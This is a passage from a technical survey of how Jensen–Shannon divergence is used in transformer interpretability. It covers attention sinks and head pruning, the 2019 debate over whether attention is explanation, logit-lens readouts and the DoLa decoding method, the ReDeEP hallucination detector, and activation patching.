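| $p$ and $r$ | 0.028 bits (0.0193 nats) | 0.278 bits (0.193 nats) |

With the sink, $r$ is closer to $p$. Without it, $q$ is closer, and in fact identical.

The chain rule for mutual information explains the reversal. Write $s_p$ and $s_q$ for the two sink shares, $\bar s$ for their average, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ for the rows after dropping the sink and rescaling. Then

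$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \mathrm{JSD}\bigl((s_p,1-s_p),(s_q,1-s_q)\bigr) + (1-\bar s)\,\mathrm{JSD}_w(\pi_p,\pi_q)$$

where the weights $w$ are proportional to $1-s_p$ and $1-s_q$. The first term is the difference in sink share. The second is the difference in how the heads treat all the other tokens, multiplied by the average share of attention that those tokens get. For $p$ and $r$ the first term is zero and the second is a tenth of 0.278 bits. For $p$ and $q$ the second term is zero and the whole 0.047 bits comes from the sink. So a sink of 90% makes a disagreement about the content count for a tenth of what it would count for alone.

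A shared attention sink also limits the JSD. If both rows give the sink at least 80% of their attention, they overlap by at least 80%, so their total variation distance is at most 0.2. The JSD in bits never exceeds the total variation distance, so it is at most 0.2 bits, or about 0.14 nats, the figure Papamichalis and Ruane report. Two heads would therefore have a low JSD even if the rest of their attention went to entirely different words. Papamichalis and Ruane argue that the order of heads within such a narrow range carries almost no information, but their own results don't quite support this. A JSD-based selection of heads hardly changed on the language models when they resampled the text, so the order is at least reproducible.

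Mixing the two conventions within one comparison is worse than using either throughout. In *sparse attention*, each position attends to only some of the tokens. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) proves that the JSD between a full row and its shortened, rescaled version depends only on the share of attention that was cut. If that share is $\alpha$, the JSD is $H_2(\alpha/2) - \tfrac12 H_2(\alpha)$ bits. Cutting 5% of the attention gives a JSD of 0.03 bits, while cutting a sink that holds 80% gives 0.61 bits, even though the relative weights of the other tokens are unchanged.

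### How often the choice matters

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how common reversals are in nine language models and one image model. They summarised each head by a single average row over the first 64 tokens, or over the whole image for the image model. They then drew 50,000 random sets of three heads from each model and checked which of two heads was closer to the third. With the JSD, keeping and dropping the sink gave different answers for 17% of the sets in the image model and 31% to 44% in the language models. Two unrelated measures would disagree half the time. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance had similar reversal rates, so switching to another standard measure doesn't help.

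These rates apply to rows averaged with geometric means, which enlarge a sink common to all the rows. In the smallest model, the sink share was 8% in the individual rows and 43% in the averages. With ordinary averages, the JSD rates were somewhat lower, between 18% and 41%. Any averaging over positions also erases patterns that depend on relative position. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends two tokens back have nearly the same average row. Papamichalis and Ruane did not test individual rows, which they list as a limitation, so the reversal rate for sums like the one used on BERT is unknown.

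A repeat of the BERT analysis used 512 passages of exactly 128 tokens, with both the opening token and the separator treated as sinks. The groupings of heads with and without the sinks agreed about as well as random groupings would, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.01 to 0.05 (1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance). Of the 144 heads, 68 gave most of their attention to the separator. With the sinks included, one cluster closely matched these 68 heads, with an overlap of 87% to 92% of the combined membership. Without the sinks, the best match was 46% to 49%.

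They call this cluster an artefact of the convention. That seems too strong to me, since those 68 BERT heads do attend mostly to the separator, and computing the JSD with the sink included revealed them. The mistake would be to infer that these heads treat the words of a sentence alike. The re-run also isn't an exact replication, because it clustered averaged rows with an algorithm, whereas the 2019 paper summed JSDs token by token and described clusters on a map.

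### Which choice works better for pruning

Neither convention is right in general, as a pruning test shows. Pruning makes a model smaller by removing heads, and a head that closely resembles another is a natural candidate. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads with the smallest JSD to their nearest neighbour, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Sink share in the averaged rows | Perplexity before pruning | Pruned by JSD with the sink | Pruned by JSD without the sink | Pruned at random (two draws) |
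|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% | 15 | 2,094 | 71 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 12 | 311 | 25 | 39, 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82% | 15 | 112 | 28 | 30, 35 |
| GPT-2 | 78% | 44 | 75 | 106 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-70M | 43% | 724 | 662 | 1,254 | 1,556, 1,085 |
| Pythia-160M | 69% | 131 | 142 | 737 | 312, 282 |
| Pythia-410M | 74% | 32 | 75 | 136 | 69, 71 |
| Pythia-1B | 70% | 22 | 45 | 63 | 85, 69 |
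| Pythia-1.4B | 80% | 20 | 33 | 593 | 54, 47 |

Dropping the attention sink worked far better on the Llama and Qwen models. Keeping it worked better on GPT-2 and all five Pythia models. In five of the nine models, the worse choice did clearly more damage than removing heads at random. The two choices worked nearly equally well on the image model.

The nine models were separated by how much the sink share varied from head to head. The size of the sink doesn't predict which choice is better, since GPT-2 and Qwen both have a sink share of 68% in their individual rows but need opposite treatment. A share that is nearly the same in every head can't be used to tell which heads are alike, but one that differs may mark real types of head. This explanation is plausible, but the rule did poorly on new models. Papamichalis and Ruane fixed it in advance and applied it to three more models. It was right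 about one and wrong about another, and the third was too close to the threshold for a prediction.

The result also depends on the pruning method. The simple version can remove both heads in a near-duplicate pair. A second version compared heads only within a layer and kept one of each pair. With this version, pruning Llama-3.2-1B using the JSD without the sink gave a perplexity of 2,642, compared with 617 with the sink, which reverses the earlier result for that model.

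### The Aitchison distance

Papamichalis and Ruane propose a different measure, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data made up of proportions. It uses only the ratios between the weights. For each row, take the natural logarithm of every weight and subtract the average of these logarithms. The Aitchison distance between two rows is the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors:

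$$d_A(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i \Bigl(\ln\frac{p_i}{g(p)} - \ln\frac{q_i}{g(q)}\Bigr)^2}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of a row's weights. Dropping the sink and rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the other weights, so the squared distance splits exactly into a sink part and a content part. In the example, the distance between $p$ and $q$ is 1.10, all from the sink, and the distance between $p$ and $r$ is 1.96, all from the content. The content part is the same whether or not the researcher removes the sink first. It also keeps the heads in the same order if the model's attention scores are all multiplied by a constant, which can change the order under the JSD.

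However, the Aitchison distance is highly sensitive to tiny weights. For example, the rows $(0.5, 0.499, 0.001)$ and $(0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001)$ differ only in where they put about a thousandth of the attention. Their JSD is 0.0005 bits, but their Aitchison distance is 5.6, almost three times the distance between $p$ and $r$. A head's output is a weighted sum of one vector per token, so a change this small would usually have little effect on it. In the tested models, pairs of weights in which the smaller was below one in a million contributed at most 4.6% of the squared distance, so the problem was mild at that level, but it could be worse elsewhere. Weights of exactly zero make the distance undefined, so the researcher has to restrict the rows to positions that are available in both. The distance also has no maximum and no direct link to error rates.

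Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping the sink rather than from the Aitchison geometry. Across pairs of heads, the content part of the Aitchison distance and the JSD without the sink had rank correlations of about 0.96 or more, although they gave different nearest neighbours for 13% to 27% of heads. In the second pruning method, the content distance did best on the Llama and Qwen models, with perplexities of 23 to 45, but on GPT-2 it raised the perplexity from 44 to 449. Using the content distance also still requires choosing which tokens count as the sink. Counting the first four tokens instead of only the first changed up to 18% of its results and up to 21% of the results from the JSD without the sink.

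### The dispute over attention as explanation

The comparisons above concern whether two attention patterns differ. Many people also want to know whether the difference affects the output, and researchers used the JSD to argue about this in a well-known 2019 dispute.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. They worked mostly with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer, an older design than the transformer. For each input, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for weights as far as possible from the originals in JSD, while limiting the change in output, measured by total variation distance, to a small set amount. Very often they found weights that differed greatly from the originals but met this limit. In one negative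 film review, the original attention focused on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network's attention parameters are trained together with the rest of the network. Choosing new weights separately for each input allows so much freedom that finding weights that barely change the prediction is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that any actual model would attend that way. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

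"Attention is not not Explanation" tested how large a JSD is normal by training eight networks that differed only in their random seed. Their attention was similar on a set of film-review sentences, but it varied widely for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records. A large JSD produced by deliberately searching for different attention is therefore less impressive for those patients. The paper excluded two news datasets as uninformative about attention because fixing the attention to be uniform barely lowered accuracy on them.

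For a fairer test, they trained a complete second network to match the first network's predictions while making its attention differ from the first's. This worked on all four remaining datasets, with an average JSD of 0.58 to 0.74 bits (reported as 0.41 to 0.51 nats) and accuracy similar to the original's. Networks trained only to match the predictions had attention that differed from the original's by just 0.06 to 0.14 bits. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention can produce nearly the same predictions in these networks, although their search made this look easier than it is.

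Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested the weights in a simple classifier that saw each word without its context. They compared the original weights with those from a second network trained to diverge more strongly. With the original weights, the classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) was between 0.75 and 0.93. With the new weights, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.70 on three datasets and didn't fall on the fourth. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though the first network's predictions could be reproduced without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may plausibly explain a prediction, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation of how the network reached it.

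Later work narrowed the result. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that you can't tell from a high JSD whether the second pattern is a reasonable alternative or a contrived one unless you already know which explanations are plausible. Clark and colleagues considered the dispute irrelevant to their own work because they wanted to know what BERT had learned rather than why it made a particular prediction. Kadem and Zheng recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that the dispute helped move the field towards removing heads and observing what changes.

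### What a report should state

The JSD between attention rows shows whether two heads, models or conditions distribute attention differently over the same tokens. Comparing it with the JSD for a suitable reference pair can also show whether the difference is larger than a trivial change would produce. It can't show whether the output depends on the difference, partly because it ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply. If two tokens have the same vector, moving all the weight from one to the other can give a JSD of 1 bit and leave the head's output unchanged.

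The most important detail to report is whether the sink was kept, and which tokens counted as the sink. I'd report the average sink share under each condition separately from the JSD without the sink, since a single JSD can't show whether the sink share or the rest of the pattern changed. If the sink takes 95% of the attention, the JSD without it describes only the remaining 5%, so readers need both figures. They also need to know which positions the rows covered, whether the researcher averaged over heads or positions before or after computing the JSD, and whether the final figure is a sum or an average. A comparison between models should include the same figure for at least one pair that differs only trivially, such as two training runs with different seeds.

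## Comparing the predictions read out at different layers

A language model makes its prediction by applying its output layer to the final hidden state, but the output layer can be applied to any hidden state of the right length. Applying it to an intermediate hidden state gives the next-token distribution the model would output if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this readout, called the logit lens, in 2020.

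### The logit lens

To use the logit lens, run the model on a prompt and keep the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and one token position. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\bigr)$$

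The prediction read out at an intermediate layer is often meaningful because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Late hidden states are therefore close to the form the output layer was trained to take as input, though early ones may not be.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) includes the normalisation in its definition of the logit lens, while *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. The choice can change the JSD, because rescaling the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but changes how evenly the probability is spread. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and halving those logits gives 51%, 31% and 19%.

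The readouts at two layers are distributions over the same vocabulary, at the same position in the same text. Like other next-token distributions, they can be computed in full, so calculating the JSD between them requires no sampling. An average over prompts still depends on which prompts are included. A high JSD means that the two readouts are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's prediction has changed, as the history of one decoding method shows.

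### Adjacent layers

Comparing each layer's prediction with the next layer's shows where the readout changes. In *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images using a 32-layer language model, to describe images in detail. For each token it produced, they computed the JSD between the predictions read out at adjacent layers.

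The JSD was large in the early layers, fell sharply around layer 18 and then stayed near zero for most tokens. For some content words, such as "boy" and "standing", it rose again near the end. The probabilities of words that didn't match the image also jumped in late layers. In several examples, the correct word, such as "sheep", had a higher probability than the wrong one, "dog", until a late layer, where the order reversed.

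Wang and colleagues then skipped layers to see which ones mattered. When they skipped the layers between the drop and the late jumps, the description stayed close to the original and kept its errors. Skipping only the layers with the late jumps preserved most of the meaning and corrected some errors. But skipping every layer between the drop and the last five produced a very different description with more errors, even though the JSD between neighbouring layers was close to zero for most of the skipped layers. Many small changes may have added up to a large one, as in the earlier example of training checkpoints. The skipped layers may also write information into the hidden state that the output layer doesn't pick up until later layers have processed it.

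The evidence here consists of illustrated examples, without counts of how often late jumps go with errors. The large values in the early layers are also hard to interpret. Two flat readouts would have a JSD near zero, so these readouts must have favoured different tokens, but the tokens may have been meaningless. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) charts another model's top tokens layer by layer, and the early layers produce fragments such as "IMARY" and "ACK" for a sentence about Puerto Rico. Moving from one such fragment to another gives a JSD near 1 bit without any progress towards an answer.

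### Each layer against the last

Comparing every layer with the last one shows how far each readout is from the model's actual prediction. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, did this with the 32-layer LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For function words and words copied from the question, the JSD became very small from the middle layers on. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", it stayed high until late. Their interpretation was that the later layers were adding factual knowledge. (Wang and colleagues describe their pattern as unique to models that process images, but this earlier result for text looks similar.)

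Their chart gives JSDs multiplied by 100,000 because the raw values were tiny, probably because the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. With LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, averaging would reduce the maximum JSD from 0.693 nats to about 0.00002. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which layer has the largest value, but it means the printed figures can't be compared with JSDs from elsewhere.

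The decoding method that Chuang and colleagues built on this observation, also called DoLa, is meant to make a model's answers more factual. At each token it selects, from a set of candidate layers $J$, the layer whose readout has the largest JSD from that of the final layer $N$:

$$M = \arg\max_{j\in J}\ \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j)$$

It then scores each token by how much its probability grew between the two layers:

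$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} \quad\text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha\max_w q_N(w), \qquad F(x) = -\infty \text{ otherwise}$$

A softmax over these scores gives the new next-token distribution. The condition, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the final layer's distribution. Without it, an almost impossible token could get the highest score because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

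Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, and the final layer gives "Seattle" 50%, "Olympia" 40% and every other token less than 5%. If the early layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 10%, the ratios of final to early probability are 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia". After the softmax, "Olympia" has 80% and is the most likely token.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points, which match the increases in a combined score for true and informative answers. Gains on other tests were smaller, and some scores fell. They also described a simpler variant that always uses the same early layer, but they preferred to choose the layer by JSD because finding the best fixed layer takes more trial runs and the best layer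 depends on the data. DoLa still needs some tuning on a validation set to choose the range of candidate layers.

### What the largest divergence selects

The rule assumes that the layer whose output diverges most from the final layer's holds a plausible but less factual prediction, but a layer that holds no prediction can diverge more than one that does.

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the early readouts that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions. It averaged 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Yu and colleagues don't name the unit, but it must be nats, because a uniform distribution over this model's 128,256 tokens has an entropy of 11.76 nats. The early readouts were therefore almost exactly uniform. Their 25 most likely tokens had an average of only 0.43 tokens in common with the full model's top 25.

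The JSD between a uniform readout and a normal prediction is close to its maximum, almost regardless of the prediction. If the final layer divides its probability equally among ten tokens, the JSD from the uniform distribution is 0.999 bits, and with 1,000 equally likely tokens it is 0.97 bits. An early layer that confidently predicted a different answer would also give a value this high, so the JSD doesn't distinguish a uniform readout from one that favors a different token.

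In the Seattle example, the informative early layer has a JSD of at most 0.32 bits from the final layer, wherever it puts its remaining 40%. A flat layer has a JSD of at least 0.75 bits, so DoLa selects the flat layer if both are candidates. The flat layer gives every token the same probability, so subtracting its logarithm lowers every token's score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. "Seattle" still leads "Olympia" by 5 to 4, and the contrast only removes the implausible tokens.

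Yu and colleagues also found that DoLa often chose the earliest layer available. They attribute the flatness of early layers' predictions to stopping before the upper layers, which sharpen the prediction. To test this, they skipped eight intermediate layers but ran the rest of the model. The resulting predictions had an average entropy of 2.27 nats and shared an average of 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. Part of the flatness may come from the readout. Their formula shows only the output matrix and a softmax. If they left out the normalisation, early hidden states, which tend to be small, would give small logits. In their example, the early logits were all below 0.3.

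Yu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but their measurements are simple enough for anyone with the model to repeat. DoLa did change the same model's answers on TruthfulQA, lowering the share of truthful ones from 89% to 79% and raising the share of informative ones from 42% to 66%. Contrasting with a perfectly flat layer couldn't have changed the answers under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but the readouts weren't perfectly flat. DoLa also includes a repetition penalty, which may account for some of the change.

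### DoLa on other models

Da Silva and colleagues re-tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, trying four ranges of candidate layers and several values of $\alpha$. They first found that Chuang and colleagues had scored each multiple-choice answer by adding up $F$ over its tokens without applying the softmax. These sums aren't log-probabilities, and an answer can score higher merely because it is longer or shorter. For LLaMA-7B, the original paper reported that DoLa raised the probability on correct answers (a score called MC2) from 0.41 to 0.64. With the softmax, it rose to 0.52.

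| Model | MC2 without DoLa | MC2 with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The table uses the settings that gave each model its highest top-answer accuracy, a related measure. Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved much, and Pythia got worse on a second test of factual accuracy. The unchanged scores are what you'd expect from contrasting with a layer whose distribution is nearly flat, but flatness can't explain why both Qwen models scored lower.

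Da Silva and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low through the earlier layers and then rise at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore can't help separate them, whether or not its readout is flat. This contradicts DoLa's assumption that the wrong answer appears early and the right one later.

The rule is still in use. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, use it to study how language models answer a personality questionnaire, restricting the readout to the seven answer options. They describe the layer with the largest JSD as the layer of strongest disagreement. However, the entropy over the options, which they also report, stays high until about layer 21 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before that point the readouts look spread across the options, so a large JSD from the final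 layer needn't mean that an early layer favoured another answer.

### Before and after a feed-forward block

In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that these blocks store much of what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues used this idea to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents supplied with the question. A hallucination here is an answer that contradicts the documents or that they don't support.

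The ReDeEP detector applies the logit lens immediately before and after the feed-forward block, and takes the JSD between the two readouts as a measure of how much stored knowledge the block added. It averages this score over the tokens of an answer. A second score, for the use of the documents, measures how similar the final hidden states of the tokens that an attention head attends to most are to that of the token being written. ReDeEP then adds up the JSD scores for selected layers and subtracts the weighted document scores for selected heads.

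In Llama-2-7B, the JSD in later layers was higher for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones. Sun and colleagues also multiplied the output of the five most relevant feed-forward blocks by ten. Truthful answers became much less likely than when the same change was made to neighbouring blocks. This shows that the five blocks affect the output, but not that the JSD measures stored knowledge, because any block with a large influence could give the same result.

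The table gives the detector's AUC on RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels. AUC is the probability that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a truthful one, so 0.5 is chance. One version of the detector works token by token, and the other compares longer passages.

| Model | Version | JSD score alone | Document score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Tokens | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
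| Llama-2-13B | Tokens | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tokens | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | Passages | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Passages | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Passages | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Adding the JSD improves the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the token version, but by up to 0.10 in the passage version. On a second dataset, it accounted for nearly all of the passage version's performance with Llama-3-8B, so its value varies widely. The choice of layers also varies. For Llama-3-8B, the token version used the blocks in 30 of the model's 32 layers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few late layers are responsible.

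The JSD might also be higher for hallucinations because it partly measures uncertainty. Suppose a block adds 1 to the logit of one of two tokens. If that token was at 50%, the JSD is 0.041 bits, but if it was already at 99%, the JSD is 0.001 bits, so the same contribution produces a JSD about 40 times as large when the two tokens started out equally likely. Sun and colleagues' comparisons are mixed. For Llama-2-7B, the model's uncertainty about its answer, measured by perplexity, was useless as a detector (0.51), so the JSD must measure something besides uncertainty. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity scored 0.62, slightly better than the JSD alone.

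*LUMINA* (2025) objects that ReDeEP depends on selecting particular heads and layers, and that a correlation with hallucination doesn't validate its scores as measures of internal knowledge and document use. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), injecting retrieved information into a model's parameters raised the JSD across its feed-forward blocks, which gives some indirect support for using JSD to measure internal knowledge. But changing the parameters might raise the JSD whether or not it adds any facts, so a convincing test needs to compare this result with a parameter change of similar size that injects irrelevant content.

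Later tests only partly support ReDeEP as a detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the passage version with both Llama-2 models. On RAGTruth answers written by the same model that computed the scores, the AUCs were 0.75 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B model, close to the original figures. On answers from all six models in the dataset, they were 0.74 and 0.73. On TRIVIA+, a new dataset with much longer documents, they fell to 0.59 and 0.60, while asking a strong language model to judge each answer gave 0.77. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ReDeEP, because none of the TRIVIA+ answers came from a Llama model and 14% to 22% of them got a default score after exceeding the graphics card's memory.

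The hidden states also contain more information than ReDeEP uses. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.80 for both Llama-2 models with a detector based on features extracted from the hidden states. The JSD score is still used, for example in the DarkLens detector of *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), which combines it with a new score for document use.

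### Checks for comparisons between layers

The entropy of each readout is useful to report alongside the JSD. High entropy at the early layer and low entropy at the late one suggest that the prediction became sharper, while low entropy at both, with a large JSD, means that the favoured tokens changed. For a feed-forward block, the entropy to report is that of the readout before the block. The JSD between a uniform distribution and the final prediction is a useful baseline. If an early layer's readout is no closer to the final prediction than the uniform distribution is, it gives no sign of progress towards that prediction.

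A layer may contain relevant information even when its readout is flat or meaningless, because the information may be in a form that the output layer can't use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens trains a small linear correction for each layer, which converts the hidden state into a form that the output layer can use, and leaves the model unchanged. Its predictions have much lower perplexity than the logit lens's and are closer to those of the final layer.

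If a jump in the JSD at some layer disappears with the tuned lens, it was probably due to a change of format. But the tuned lens also has a bias. It is trained to agree with the final layer, so a small JSD shows that the final prediction can be recovered from the hidden state, not that the model would have output it at that point. Training also takes extra computation. Bu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the final layer fell with depth overall but moved irregularly for individual tokens. They gave the extra computation as a reason not to use the tuned lens, and used the cosine similarity between hidden states instead.

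When a method uses the JSD to select a layer, as DoLa does, the results should include how often it selected each layer and how well a fixed layer performs, with the same amount of tuning for both approaches. The earliest candidate is the most informative fixed layer to try. If it performs as well as choosing the layer with the largest JSD, computing the JSD was unnecessary.

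## Comparing next-token predictions across prompts and interventions

When two prompts lead a model to different predictions, the JSD between the two next-token distributions measures how much they differ, but not where in the model the difference arises. Researchers look for the source by changing one internal activation and checking whether the JSD falls or rises.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one recorded on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the prediction. The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one. If the model now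 predicts "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. Repeating the third run for every head or layer shows where that information is.

What activation patching reveals depends on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that changing the landmark in a sentence helps locate where the model processes the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian helps locate where it processes the language.

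The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from prompt A into the run on prompt B tests whether it is sufficient to produce A's prediction. If it is, the gap between the two predictions should close. Copying from B into the run on A tests whether A's own activation is necessary, in which case a gap should open between A's normal prediction and the patched one. The two tests can give different results. If a prediction needs two components working together, restoring either one alone closes none of the gap, but breaking either one destroys the prediction, so a site that fails the first test may still matter. If either component is enough alone, restoring one closes the gap, and breaking only one leaves the prediction intact.

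With the JSD, the share of the gap that a patch closes is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\,p_A)}{\mathrm{JSD}(p_B,\,p_A)}$$

The share of the JSD that a patch closes can overstate how far the prediction has moved. Suppose prompt A gives $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and prompt B gives $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$, and the patch moves B's probabilities halfway to A's, to $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$. The JSD from A's prediction falls from 0.365 to 0.099 bits, so the patch closes 73% of it. This happens because the JSD grows roughly with the square of the gap between the predictions, so halving the gap leaves about a quarter of the JSD. The same formula with the Jensen–Shannon distance gives 48%.

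A patch can also raise its score by damaging the model. If prompt A makes one film title certain and prompt B makes another certain, a patch that spreads the probability evenly over ten titles, including both of these, closes 24% of the gap, even though A's title has a probability of only 10%. Patching in activations from an unrelated prompt would show how much of a score comes from such damage.

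### Locating the effect of hints about a user

Yan and colleagues used patching to choose the layers for their study of hints about race, gender and age. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the film request in the hinted conversation. They then ran the neutral conversation and, one layer at a time, replaced the hidden state at the same position with the recorded one, just after the attention heads added their output. The baseline was the JSD, in nats, between the hinted and neutral predictions for the first token of the answer. Each layer's score was the fraction of this baseline that its patch removed.

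Yan and colleagues added 0.005 nats to the baseline in the score's denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. This raises scores, so a patch that changes nothing scores 50% when the baseline is also 0.005 nats. The boost is smaller for patches that close more of the gap, and a patch that closes all of it scores 100% with or without the added constant. The layers keep their order within a pair, but the differences between their scores shrink, most of all in pairs with low baselines, which therefore have less influence on the ranking. Yan and colleagues also dropped the pairs with the lowest 40% of baselines, because patching reveals little when the two predictions are already nearly the same. They counted negative scores as zero, so a layer that closes 30% of the gap for half of the pairs and widens it by 30% for the other half would average 15%. Overshooting lowers the score,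 which can't exceed 100% because the JSD is never negative, although the paper describes scores above 100% as patches that overshoot.

They averaged the scores and kept the ten highest-ranked layers for each model and type of hint. The paper doesn't list these layers by number. If the patch replaces the whole hidden state, patching the final layer must close the entire gap, because only that layer's feed-forward block and the output layer come afterwards, and neither uses information from other positions. Late layers would then tend to score well even if the model had finished processing the hints much earlier. But depth alone can't explain the rankings, because it would select the same ten layers every time, whereas combining the sets for two attributes, such as race and gender, gave between 12 and 26 layers.

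Yan and colleagues chose the JSD over KL divergence because it is symmetric, has a maximum, and stays stable when the predictions overlap little. The last reason mattered most to them, because the first token of a film title may have a substantial probability after a hint and almost none without it, which can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. The choice changed the result only modestly. When they repeated the ranking with symmetric KL divergence or total variation distance, seven to nine of the top ten layers were the same, compared with about three expected for two random sets of ten from a 32-layer model.

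In the high-divergence samples inspected, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the JSD. These tokens were the first pieces of titles associated with the hinted identity, not common function words. This is good evidence that the JSD was measuring the intended effect in those samples. It is weaker evidence for samples with a low JSD, and some concentration is normal because a model usually gives most of its probability to a few tokens.

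The measurement covers only the first token of a list of five films. If the hint leaves the first film unchanged but replaces the other four, the baseline can be close to zero, and the pair may drop out of the ranking. Yan and colleagues measured the change in the recommendations themselves by comparing the films' plot summaries and counting the films associated with each identity, not with the JSD.

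### Controls with the same effect on the output

Changing a model's activations usually changes its output somewhat, whatever the intervention represents. A common control is a random vector of the same length as the real intervention, but it may disturb the model much less than the real intervention does.

A random vector may change a model's output much less than a real intervention of equal length, because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the output may be sensitive to relatively few directions among them. For example, the hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 components. If the output responded equally to 100 directions and ignored the rest, and the intervention lay entirely within those 100, the component of a random vector within them would be about 17% of the vector's full length. For small changes, the random vector would cause a JSD only about 3% as large as the intervention's.

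*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could report that someone had altered their activations, using random vectors as a control. If a random vector disturbed the output less than the real intervention did, a model might appear to recognise the particular alteration when it was only reacting to a larger disturbance. Ferrara therefore matched the two by their effect on the output instead of by vector length. The study ran the altered and unaltered model on the same text, computed the JSD between their next-token distributions at each position, and averaged over positions. Ferrara then adjusted the random vector's length until its average JSD equalled that of the real intervention.

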